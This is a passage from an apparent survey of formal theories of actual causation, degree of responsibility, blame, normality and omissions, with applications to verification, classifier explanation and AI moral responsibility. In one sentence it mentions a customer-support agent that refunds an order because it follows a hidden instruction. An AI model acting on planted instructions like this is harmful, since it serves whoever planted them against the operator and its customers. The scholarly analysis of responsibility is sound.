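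The degrees of responsibility in the two elections stay the same. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is a cause by itself, so *m* is 1 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, any six votes together form a cause, because Mr. B would have lost 5–6 if all six voters had switched. Each vote belongs to such a group, so *m* is 6 and the degree is 1/6.

Suzy's degree does change, to 1/2. Her throw is a cause only with *BH* held fixed, and holding it fixed now counts toward *m*, so *m* is 2. The backup lowers her degree without any special rule about unreasonable contingencies.

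The new score also changes less from model to model than the verdicts about what is a cause. When either the match or the lightning is enough to burn the forest, they form a joint cause in the simple model, and each has degree 1/2. In Halpern's model with three extra variables for how the fire started, each is a full cause, but only with one variable held fixed, so each still has degree 1/2. In the model that contains only *B*, however, the lightning has degree 1/2 and the match has degree 0, so the choice of model can still remove the arsonist's responsibility.

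### Blame as expected responsibility

A degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, which the agent may have been unable to know. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. They represent those beliefs as a set *K* of situations the agent considers possible, with a probability Pr for each. A situation is a causal model and a context, so an agent can be unsure of the facts (whether a patient has high blood pressure) or of how the world works (whether a drug has side effects).

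The degree of blame for setting *X* to *x* is then the expected degree of responsibility:

db = Σ dr((*M*<sub>*X*←*x*</sub>, *u*), *X* = *x*, φ) · Pr(*M*, *u*), summed over all situations (*M*, *u*) in *K*.

In words, for each situation the agent considered possible, one supposes that the agent acts, works out the degree of responsibility (dr), and multiplies it by the probability of that situation. One then adds up the results.

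Chockler and Halpern's main example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have degree 0. Before shooting, each marksman considers ten situations equally likely, and his own rifle is live in only one of them. Each marksman's degree of blame is therefore 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

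A marksman who is wrongly certain that his gun is loaded with blanks can have responsibility 1 and blame 0. If only actual beliefs counted, ignorance would be a complete excuse, so Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use the beliefs that the agent *should* have had. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of this side effect, the degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. But if the side effect is well documented, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to those beliefs. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so the parties have to argue about which one to use.

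One can also assess blame using beliefs formed after the event, which may give a very different result. In an example from Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, there is a 10% chance that spraying will make the difference, so its expected cost is $30. Once the neighbor has a cold, we know he was not immune. Of every 30 people who would catch a cold after the spraying, 20 would have caught one anyway, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the corresponding damage is $100.

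Halpern suggests that blame can also help with the polluted river example. When 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, company B is not a cause under the 2015 definition, so its responsibility is 0. But suppose B, before dumping its 60 kilograms, had thought company A equally likely to dump 50 or 100. If A had dumped 50, B's pollution would have been decisive, so B's degree of blame is 1/2.

### Comparisons with people's judgments

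Between 2010 and 2013, the psychologists Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan ran experiments in which participants judged how responsible individual members were for their team's result. As the formula predicts, participants assigned more responsibility to members who had been closer to changing the result.

Participants' judgments contradicted the definition in one comparison, where both members of a two-person team failed at their tasks. If the team needed only one success, either member could have saved it, so each has degree of responsibility 1. If it needed two, one member's success would not have been enough, so each has degree 1/2. Participants nevertheless assigned more responsibility when the team needed two successes.

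The experimenters explained this by how important each member had seemed beforehand. They defined a person's criticality as 1 − *p*(team succeeds if the person fails)/*p*(team succeeds if the person succeeds). When the team needs both members, one failure rules out success, so criticality is 1 − 0 = 1. When it needs only one, and each member has a 50% chance of succeeding, criticality is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. They found that both criticality and closeness to changing the result affected people's judgments. Halpern says the experiments also suggested that people consider how many ways there are to reach a situation in which the person would have been decisive, whereas the responsibility formula uses only the shortest.

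Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, then tested the formula on votes. They asked 208 people in the United States about committees of three or five members voting on a policy. The 170 situations differed in the members' parties, which party supported the policy, how each member voted and how many votes the policy needed. Each participant saw 17 of them and rated voters' responsibility from 0 to 100.

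For every threshold, average ratings rose as voters came closer to being decisive. But voters with the same degree of responsibility received different ratings. Decisive voters for a policy that passed were rated highest when it needed only one vote, and decisive voters against a policy that failed were rated highest when it needed all five. In both cases, the voter was the only one of the five committee members to vote that way, and Gerstenberg and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to how unusual the vote was. People who voted against their own party also received higher ratings, and the formula accounts for neither effect.

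Participants rated only voters whose side had won, so the experiment did not test whether people agree with the formula that a voter on the losing side has no responsibility. Gerstenberg and colleagues also left out every situation in which most committee members voted against their own party.

### What the score leaves out

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree of responsibility 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although a winning voter in the second election could fairly object that 99 other people voted the same way.

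The score also has no term for the size of a contribution. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a score of 1/2, but their formula gives each a score of 1, because the porch would have held without either load. Both people get the same score either way, though many would hold the first more responsible.

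As a remedy, they propose giving each variable a weight and dividing the weight of *X* by the combined weight of *X* and the variables that must change. Both people still score 1 here, because no other variable has to change. The remedy does help if either load alone would have broken the porch. If the porch held only 50 pounds, for example, the scores would be 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9 and 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1.

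Halpern later called the formula "naive" and considered alternatives. One was 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which would lower a voter's score in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Another was the share of possible changes that would make someone decisive. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, both can split their votes, and all eleven go to Mr. B. The second voter becomes decisive if the first gives Mr. B three, four or five votes. Those are three of the eight possible changes, so the second voter's score would be 3/8 instead of 1/2.

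Under the original formula, the second voter would still score 1/2 with only one vote to the first voter's thousand, because changing the whole block counts as one change. If a thousand separate people had cast those thousand votes, the second voter's one vote would have scored 1/501. The score therefore depends on how the modeler divides the world into variables, even when the vote count is the same.

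The definitions also have no term for intention or duty. If a curious child pokes a gun's trigger and kills his father, the child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may be 0 because he did not consider this outcome possible. Chockler and Halpern think beliefs capture part of what people mean by intention, but a full account would need the agent's motives and preferences. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later added a measure of how much the agent values each outcome.

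An omission can have as high a degree of responsibility as any act. Alechina and colleagues consider a plan that succeeds only if two tasks are both performed, so that *Fin* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂). If an agent doesn't perform the first task but the second is performed, that omission is the only cause of the failure and has degree 1. If neither task is performed, each omission has degree 1/2.

The two men in the drowning cases therefore both score 1, one for holding a swimmer under and the other for not throwing the ring. Suppose instead that ten people hold the first swimmer under, and any one of them could have drowned her alone. Nine would have to let go before the tenth became decisive, so each has degree 1/10. If ten people stand on the jetty and none of them throws the ring to the second swimmer, each has degree 1, because any one of them could have saved her. Each bystander was closer to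 preventing a death than each killer was, but few people would conclude that the bystanders were more responsible. The scores would also be the same if one of the bystanders were a lifeguard.

Courts do not divide liability by degree of responsibility either. Chockler and Halpern point out that under a standard principle of American tort law, another wrongdoer's contribution does not reduce a defendant's legal responsibility. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, Suzy and Billy each have degree of responsibility 1/2, but if Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy rather than only $50.

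### Checking hardware and software

The missing terms matter less for a circuit, which has no duties or intentions, and engineers often want to know how close a component is to being decisive. A component with degree 1 for a system's correct operation is a single point of failure, while a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive the loss of any two such components.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes several uses of these concepts in model checking, where a program tests whether every possible behavior of a design satisfies a written specification. If the design passes, engineers still need to know whether the specification was thorough. To find out, they commonly change one element of the design at a time and check whether the changed design fails, which is a but-for test.

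Suppose the specification requires every request to be granted eventually, and in the design one request is followed by three grants. The specification still holds if any one grant is removed, so the but-for test suggests that it does not cover any of them. But once two grants are removed, satisfying the specification depends on the third, so each grant has degree of responsibility 1/3. Many low scores may mean that the design contains redundant parts, or that the specification is incomplete, for instance because the engineers needed three grants but did not write that down.

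Engineers also use the scores when they simulate a circuit with some inputs left unknown. If this leaves the output unknown, they have to decide which inputs to fill in. Chockler reports that ranking the inputs by degree of responsibility is a good way to determine the output by filling in only a few.

Exact degrees of responsibility take too long to compute except in very small systems, so programs look only for causes that meet some threshold. An engineer who wants only causes with a degree of at least 1/3 can ignore every contingency with more than two changes. For one element in a design with 100 two-valued variables, this leaves 4,951 contingencies to check, compared with 2⁹⁹ for an unrestricted search.

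### Explaining a classifier's output

The same score can show which input features mattered most to a trained classifier's decision. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives an example with four features, each 0 or 1. The input (1, 0, 0, 1) receives the label 0. Changing the first feature alone changes the label, so that feature has degree 1. Changing the second changes the label only if the third and fourth change as well, so its degree is 1/3. These degrees can be computed without knowing how the classifier works internally, by trying different inputs and observing the labels.

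Bertossi also connects the score to an older method for finding faults in circuits. A minimal diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain the circuit's behavior, with no unnecessary members. A component is an actual cause of the malfunction exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and its degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that contains it. Programs that solve one problem can therefore help solve the other.

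Changing features freely assumes that they do not influence one another, which led to false causes in Strobel and colleagues' food-assistance example. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary bank that checks men's credit and rejects all women without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. SHAP, a widely used tool for scoring the features behind a prediction, divides responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit, although the bank never checked her credit.

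The case has the same structure as the rock-throwing example. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, so her gender is not a but-for cause. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check, she would have gotten the loan as a man. Her gender is therefore an actual cause, with degree 1/2 on Alechina and colleagues' version of the score, and her credit has degree 0.

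Urbaniak and colleagues replaced the formula with an average that a computer can estimate by sampling. Their program repeatedly draws a set of variables to hold at their actual values and a new value for the candidate cause. It then checks whether the outcome would have changed with the new value and whether the outcome would have persisted without the new value. They proved that, under certain conditions, the average is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. In all ten checks on an artificial model, including cases of preemption and overdetermination, the results agreed with the definition of actual causation. The method also worked on models too large for an exact search.

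Unlike Bertossi's procedure, this one needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened, and the user has to choose how likely each set of variables is to be drawn. If the outcome depends on the candidate only when one rare set is held fixed, the program may never draw that set, or the many other sets may reduce the average almost to zero. Chockler and Halpern's formula avoids this low average because it uses only the contingency that needs the fewest changes, but finding that contingency makes exact scores slow to compute.

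## From 2007: Omissions, and why the equations alone are not enough

A homeowner goes on vacation in hot, dry weather, her neighbor does not water her flowers, and they die. Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, model this with three variables. *H* is 1 if the weather is hot, *W* is 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers, and *D* is 1 if they die, with *D* = min(*H*, 1 − *W*). In the actual context, *H* is 1 and *W* is 0. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbor had watered them, so the hot weather and the neighbor's failure to water are both but-for causes.

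Everyone else's failure to water the flowers passes the same test. If we add a variable for each person who could have watered them, these variables are all 0, and setting any one of them to 1 saves the flowers. McDonald notes that a simple counterfactual account makes the Queen's failure to water the flowers a cause of their death. Her degree of responsibility would be 1, the same as the neighbor's.

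Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Ned Hall. Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors. His own doctor forgets to give him his medicine, and he is still sick the next day. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so their failures count as causes too. A modeler could leave those doctors out, but not if the model also has to cover their own patients.

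Causal models have this problem because they treat acting and not acting as two values of one variable, without marking either as special. If we replace *W* with a variable *G* that is 1 if the neighbor neglects the flowers, the equation becomes *D* = min(*H*, *G*). This has the same form as the equation for a forest fire that needs both lightning and a match, so the neighbor's neglect has the same role in the model as the arsonist's dropping the match.

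Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Hitchcock (2007) observed that some, but by no means all, think an outcome can depend on an omission without the omission being a cause.

### Two cases with the same equations

Positive actions raise the same difficulty. In an example that Hitchcock adapted from Hiddleston, an assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but decides against it at the last minute. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, which would have neutralized the poison if there had been any. The victim drinks the coffee and survives.

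The variables in this story match those in the forest fire where either source is enough.

| Forest fire | Coffee |
|---|---|
| *L* = 1: lightning strikes | *R* = 1: the assassin refrains from adding poison |
| *MD* = 1: the arsonist drops a match | *B* = 1: the bodyguard adds the antidote |
| *FF* = 1: the forest burns | *V* = 1: the victim survives |
| *FF* = max(*L*, *MD*) | *V* = max(*R*, *B*) |

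The 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition counts the match as a cause of the fire, so it also counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. If the assassin had added the poison, the victim would have survived only if the bodyguard added the antidote. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, because there was no poison to neutralize.

Halpern's 2015 version also treats the two cases alike. It makes the match part of a joint cause with the lightning, and the antidote part of a joint cause with the assassin's restraint. The degree of responsibility is also the same in both cases, 1/2.

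No further adjustment of AC2 could separate the two cases, because their models have the same equations once we rename the variables (they are isomorphic). A definition that uses only the equations and the context must therefore classify the antidote and the match the same way. Hall argued in 2007 that the problem affects safeguards in general. A neighborhood patrol that stops a burglary causes a family to sleep peacefully, but a patrol on a night when no burglar comes does not, even though it would have stopped one.

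### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern looked for the missing information in an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they are more likely to change something exceptional than something routine. Suppose a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual, runs into unusually bad traffic, and gets home ten minutes late. People say he was late because of the traffic, not because he didn't leave at 5:20.

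To capture this, Halpern ranked each possible situation (a complete set of values for the variables) by how normal it is, with rank 0 for the most normal situations and higher ranks for less normal ones. He then added to AC2(a) the requirement that the changes that prevent the outcome hold in some situation ranked no higher than the actual one. For Billy and the 100 doctors, the ranks are as follows.

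| Situation | Rank |
|---|---|
| Billy has no doctor, and nobody treats him | 0 |
| Billy has a doctor, who treats him | 1 |
| Billy has a doctor, but nobody treats him (what happened) | 2 |
| Billy has a doctor, but a different doctor treats him | 3 |

To show that Billy's own doctor's failure to treat him was a cause, we imagine that this doctor did treat him, a situation with rank 1. To show the same for another doctor, we would have to imagine a situation with rank 3, which the new requirement excludes, so only the failure of Billy's own doctor is a cause.

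Halpern's treatment of the antidote case is less successful. He gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with only one of them, and rank 2 to coffee with both. He concludes that the antidote is not a cause because a situation with poison is less normal than what happened. But the actual situation (antidote alone) and the one needed to show causation (poison alone) both have rank 1, and his requirement allows ties, so the antidote still counts as a cause.

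Halpern had considered excluding ties in normality, but then, if all ways of voting are equally normal, no vote for the winner of a 6–5 election would be a cause of the victory. The alternative is to rank poison alone as less normal than antidote alone, an ordering that Halpern and Hitchcock later found unnatural.

They solved this by dropping the numbers and allowing some situations to be incomparable. They write *s* ≽ *s′* if situation *s* is at least as normal as *s′*, and *s* ≻ *s′* if it is strictly more normal. If neither *s* ≽ *s′* nor *s′* ≽ *s* holds, the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally normal. As a rough guide, *s* is more normal than *s′* if some variables have more typical values in *s* and none have less typical ones. If each situation is more typical in some respect, they are usually incomparable.

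A witness is the situation that results from the changes in AC2(a), in which the outcome does not occur. Under the revised definition, *X* = *x* is a cause of φ if it satisfies the 2005 version with a witness at least as normal as the actual situation:

*s*<sub>*X*=*x′*, *W*=*w*, *u*</sub> ≽ *s*<sub>*u*</sub>

This distinguishes the antidote from the match. People do not typically put poison or antidote in coffee. The actual situation contains antidote without poison, and the witness contains poison without antidote, so the two are incomparable in normality and the antidote is not a cause. In the forest fire, lightning and dropped matches are both unusual. The actual situation contains both and the witness contains neither, so the witness is more normal and the match remains a cause.

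By this reasoning, the assassin's restraint is not a cause of the victim's survival either, because it has the same witness as the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive.

Other cases need a more careful ordering. Suppose two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first adds an antidote to the victim's drink, and the second adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is there. Let *A* be 1 when the first adds the antidote, *P* be 1 when the second adds the poison, and *V* be 1 when the victim survives. Then *P* = *A* and *V* = max(*A*, 1 − *P*). If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival under the 2005 version. Many people disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

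Treating both substances as atypical still makes the antidote a cause, because the witness contains only the poison and is therefore more normal than the actual situation, which contains both. Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank the ways in which the poison could depend on the antidote. It is most typical for the second bodyguard never to add poison, less typical to add it only after the antidote, and least typical to add it regardless. The witness is more typical than the actual situation in having no antidote, but less typical in having a bodyguard who adds poison regardless. The two situations are therefore incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause.

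An anonymous referee raised another difficult case, in which a dam holds during abnormally heavy rain and saves a town from flooding. If dams typically hold, this one breaking would be less normal than what happened, so its holding would not count as a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that what is typical can depend on the rain, and that a dam breaking in rain this heavy would not be atypical. Both repairs are plausible, but each adjusts the ordering after a simpler one produced an unwanted result, so neither shows that the method would predict people's judgments in a new case.

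### Better and worse causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ordering to compare causes, grading each cause by its most normal witness. When a struck match starts a fire, for example, the oxygen in the air is also a but-for cause, but air without oxygen is so abnormal that we hardly consider that possibility. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the presence of oxygen would be as good a cause as the match.

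An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser supports the idea that norms affect such judgments. Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both acts are necessary for the problem. On a scale from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree), participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant.

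Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference. They also tested a version in which professors were allowed to take pens.

| Rule about pens | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Professors must buy their own | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Professors may take them too | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The assistant's rating rose by about one point even though the assistant did nothing different. Halpern and Hitchcock see this as evidence that people compare causes with one another. On their account, the professor is the better cause under the first rule because the professor's witness, in which only the assistant takes a pen, fits the department's policy.

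The professor and the assistant both acted, so these ratings measure the effect of breaking a rule. They do not show whether people consider an act more of a cause than an omission with the same result. In a 2008 study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, which Halpern and Hitchcock also cite, participants were more likely to say that an action caused an outcome if they thought the action was morally wrong. If the same is true of omissions, people should be more likely to say that a neighbor caused the flowers to die by not watering them if the neighbor had promised to do so.

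The law treats some later acts as breaking the connection between an earlier act and a harm. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law considers Anne's negligence a cause of the fire if Bob didn't notice the gasoline, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously.

To model this, Halpern and Hitchcock treat malice as less normal than negligence, and negligence as less normal than Bob's kind of carelessness. Each person's witness removes that person's fault and keeps the other's. If Bob was careless, Anne's witness contains his carelessness and Bob's contains her negligence. Anne's witness is more normal, so she is the better cause. If Bob was malicious, Anne's witness contains his malice and is less normal than Bob's, so Bob is the better cause.

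This gives the right order in both cases, but Anne still counts as a cause when Bob is malicious. Reproducing the legal rule would also require a threshold below which a cause no longer counts, which the ordering does not provide.

### Four positions on omissions

In the flower example, the witness for the hot weather is cool weather with no watering, and the witness for the neighbor's failure is hot weather with watering. Halpern and Hitchcock use these two witnesses to reconstruct four positions that philosophers have taken. In the table, "cool" and "watered" stand for the two witnesses, and "actual" for what happened.

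| Position | Normality ordering | The neighbor's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | Not a cause |
| Omissions are secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | cool ≻ watered ≽ actual | A lesser cause than the weather |
| Omissions are genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | cool and watered about equal, both ≽ actual | About as good a cause as the weather |
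| It depends on what the neighbor was supposed to do (McGrath) | watered ≽ actual only if there was a duty or expectation to water | A cause only in that case |

The first position treats doing nothing as more normal than acting, so no omission ever has a suitable witness. The third counts the neighbor's failure to water the flowers as a full cause, but it also counts every other neighbor's failure as one. The fourth can distinguish her failure from theirs if, for example, she had promised to water the flowers, the two households had a standing agreement, or she saw the flowers wilting and knew she could easily save them.

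Even the fourth position leaves some cases unclear. Livengood asked about a neighbor who had agreed to water the flowers but was known to be unreliable. She had a duty to water them, but nobody would have expected her to. If low expectations made her less of a cause, people could escape responsibility by becoming known for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she would be just as blameworthy, but that people would call her less of a cause because they would assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her.

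Because the method can represent all four positions, it can show where they disagree but not which is correct. The four camps accept the same equation and agree that watering would have saved the flowers, so they disagree only about what is normal or how much a difference in normality matters.

Halpern and Hitchcock also warn that it is not always clear what counts as an omission, which is a problem for anyone who thinks omissions are never causes. They imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. On that view, holding her breath caused her survival if it was an action, but not if it was merely the absence of breathing, even though her body did the same thing either way. Anyone asking whether an AI system caused a harm or only allowed it faces the same uncertainty when deciding what counts as the system doing nothing.

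### Whether norms make causation subjective

Many philosophers think causation is an objective feature of the world. Halpern and Hitchcock expect them to object that causation would become subjective if it depended on what is normal, since people disagree about that. It would also depend on laws and office policies, which societies invent, and on moral values. Different contexts would call for different norms. And since things can be more or less normal, causation would become vague.

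Halpern and Hitchcock accept all of this for actual causation but deny that it is a problem. Given suitable variables, the equations are objectively right or wrong, and one could in principle test them by intervening. Actual causation is a more specialized idea that people use afterwards to assign responsibility for an outcome. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that its usual purpose is to identify what someone should correct, so it makes sense to consider norms. The choice of norms is not arbitrary either, because a lawyer who relied on one in court would have to argue for it.

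This is a good answer for a court, which has to decide anyway what a defendant ought to have done. It is less helpful to someone who hoped to settle causation first and use that to decide who had acted wrongly. Halpern and Hitchcock note that one must identify the relevant norms before assessing causation. That is possible when the norm is a rule about pens, but not when it is "don't cause problems", because nobody can tell whether a person has broken that norm without first deciding what the person caused. A rule against an AI system causing harm is circular in the same way.

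A different objection is that the most noticeable cause need not be the only one. John Stuart Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination". On this view, the oxygen is as much a cause of the fire as the match, even though we have no reason to mention it. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already treat all the conditions equally. They think the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective.

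McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* gives three reasons to avoid building norms into causation. First, there are many kinds of norms, and a complete theory would have to explain which ones count and how to weigh them when they conflict. Second, if rules about who may borrow pens help determine what causes what, causation is not independent of human minds and language. Third, as Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer argue in *Cause without Default* (2017), building norms in gives an implausible account of human psychology.

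### Requiring better models

If norms do not explain why the antidote and the match differ, the problem may be the model. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) had already asked what makes a model appropriate. After a serious traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each could support their answer with a model whose equations are accurate.

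They could not give a complete set of rules for choosing variables, but they did show that some choices are wrong:

- Different variables should not represent logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, the model allows an impossible intervention in which she says it loudly without saying it.
- The values of a single variable should exclude one another. If one variable is 1 when Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 when Billy's does, it cannot represent both rocks hitting, or neither. In that model, Suzy's throw is not a cause under any contingency.
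- A variable needs enough values. If soldiers obey a major over a sergeant, a model in which each officer can only order them to march or say nothing cannot represent conflicting orders.

They also suggest checking whether a verdict stays stable as one adds variables. If it keeps changing, a lawyer should object to any particular model. If it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model.

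None of these rules obviously excludes the simple model of the antidote. Blanchard and Schaffer therefore proposed a stronger one, that a model must include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. The antidote model leaves out whether any poison was neutralized. Let *N* be 1 if this happens. The equations become:

- *N* = min(1 − *R*, *B*)
- *V* = max(*R*, *N*)

These equations have the same form as those for the two rock-throwers. The assassin's restraint corresponds to Suzy's hit, and the antidote to Billy's throw. Like Billy's throw, the antidote is a backup that never had any effect, so it is not a cause. Unlike the normality ordering, however, the new model makes the assassin's restraint a cause of the victim's survival.

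McDonald objects that "essential structure" is too vague, because modelers are left to decide what is essential from their intuitions about causes. She replaces it with a rule she calls Evident Mediation. Suppose we add a variable *M* between *X* and *Z*, so that *M* depends on *X* and *Z* depends on *M*.

- *M* fully mediates if it replaces *X* in the equation for *Z*. If Suzy throws alone, her rock's hitting the window fully mediates between her throw and the window breaking.
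- *M* partially mediates if *X* remains in the equation for *Z* as well. *N* partially mediates between *R* and *V*, because the equation for *V* contains both *R* and *N*.

A model may omit full mediators, but it must include every event that would be a partial mediator if added. This also explains why the rock-throwing model needs a variable for Billy's hit, which might otherwise look like a trick to get the right answer.

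It is harder to see why the rule leaves the forest fire unchanged. Halpern's variable for a fire started by the match alone partially mediates between the lightning and the fire. If the rule required including this variable, the match would no longer be a cause. McDonald could answer that different variables must represent distinct events, and that a fire started by the match alone is not distinct from the fire. But the neutralization of poison is not fully distinct from the presence of poison either, since poison must be present to be neutralized.

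McDonald concedes that checking whether a model satisfies her rule depends partly on whether its verdicts match our intuitions. The rule also does not give the usual verdict when someone adds poison only because the antidote is already there. Even with a variable for neutralization, the antidote still counts as a cause of survival. McDonald is inclined to accept this, and suggests that people resist it because calling the antidote a cause would normally credit the bodyguard, whose act here also created the danger.

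Blanchard and Schaffer use the rule that a model should represent only serious possibilities, not Evident Mediation, to solve the problem of omissions. The Queen's watering the plants is not a serious possibility, so her failure to water them cannot appear in a suitable model and is not a cause.

Someone still has to decide which possibilities are serious. McDonald points out that if that decision depends on human purposes or expectations, actual causation is again not independent of our minds. A person could accept this and still believe that the underlying causal structure is objective, as Halpern and Hitchcock essentially do.

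## 2012–2023: Blameworthiness, intention and moral responsibility

A guest who turns on the light in a hotel room may cause a short circuit, but nobody would hold the guest morally responsible for it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses this example to separate causing an outcome from being answerable for it. On the usual philosophical view, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if three conditions hold:

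- Control: the agent had the right sort of control over the action.
- Cause: the action caused the outcome.
- Knowledge: the agent believed that some other action would have avoided responsibility for the outcome.

As worded, the knowledge condition is circular, because it mentions responsibility. Each account below replaces it with a comparison of probabilities.

Philosophers argue about the control condition because it raises the problem of free will. Beckers avoids this problem for AI systems by counting an action as under a system's control if it results from the correct operation of the system's program. The causal model then needs only an action variable, with one value for each thing the system could do. A robot that drops a patient because its motor breaks would fail this condition. A customer-support agent that refunds an order because it follows a hidden instruction probably meets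 it, since its program ran as usual. But "correct operation" is less clear for a language model than for a conventional program, because no developer has written down what the model should do in every case.

### Minimising the chance of being a cause

Braham and van Hees (2009) gave an influential formal account in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, which the philosophy journal *Mind* published in 2012. To assign responsibility when many people's choices combine, they described such situations as games, in which each player picks a strategy and the strategies together determine the outcome.

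They define causes by the NESS test, which the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré stated in 1959 and Richard Wright later developed. Suppose three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger, and any two of them would have been enough. Each walker belongs to a sufficient pair that would not be sufficient without them, so all three are causes, even though the jogger would still have been freed if any one of them had not helped.

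A player is responsible for an outcome if the player's strategy was a cause of it and a reasonable alternative had a higher "avoidance potential". A strategy's avoidance potential is how often it avoids being a cause, given what the other players might do. The 2009 version counts combinations of the other players' choices, while Braham and van Hees use probabilities in *Voids or Fragmentation*. Under both versions, people should choose the reasonable option least likely to make them a cause of the bad outcome.

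Because the account includes the word "reasonable", it excuses a driver who hands over a car to an armed carjacker, even if the carjacker then uses it in a robbery where people are hurt. The account can also leave nobody responsible. If two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and each must guess between a station and a café, they may miss each other, but neither had an option less likely to cause this.

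### Blameworthiness and cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead measure how much the agent could have lowered the probability of the outcome itself. For an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and an outcome φ, they define:

δ = max(0, Pr([*A* ← *a*] φ) − Pr([*A* ← *a′*] φ))

Here *A* is the agent's action variable, and the probabilities come from what the agent believed before acting or, as with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, should have believed. In one example, six people will die if no one pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot help five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who does not pull it has a δ of 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth.

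They then adjust for cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. His δ is 1, but people don't normally blame someone for declining to die. The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is therefore:

db = δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

In this formula, *c* is the expected cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest score across the alternatives. If dying has a cost of 90 for Bob and doing nothing has a cost of 0, his blameworthiness is 10/100 = 0.1 when *N* is 100, but 910/1000 = 0.91 when *N* is 1,000. Bob's score therefore depends largely on the choice of *N*, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

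The formula also gives high scores to people whom few would blame. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one has a blameworthiness of 1 for the one death, if cost is ignored. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that other people might call their measure "responsibility". Good outcomes raise a further problem, because the formula gives Bob a score of 1 for Tom's being alive on an ordinary day when Bob could have shot him. To avoid praising Bob for this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise against a default action, usually doing nothing, whereas they measure blame against every available alternative.

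### What the agent intended

The person who diverts the trolley wants to save five people and would be glad if the sixth escaped. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome by an action if the agent would have had no reason to prefer that action had the outcome been fixed whatever the agent did.

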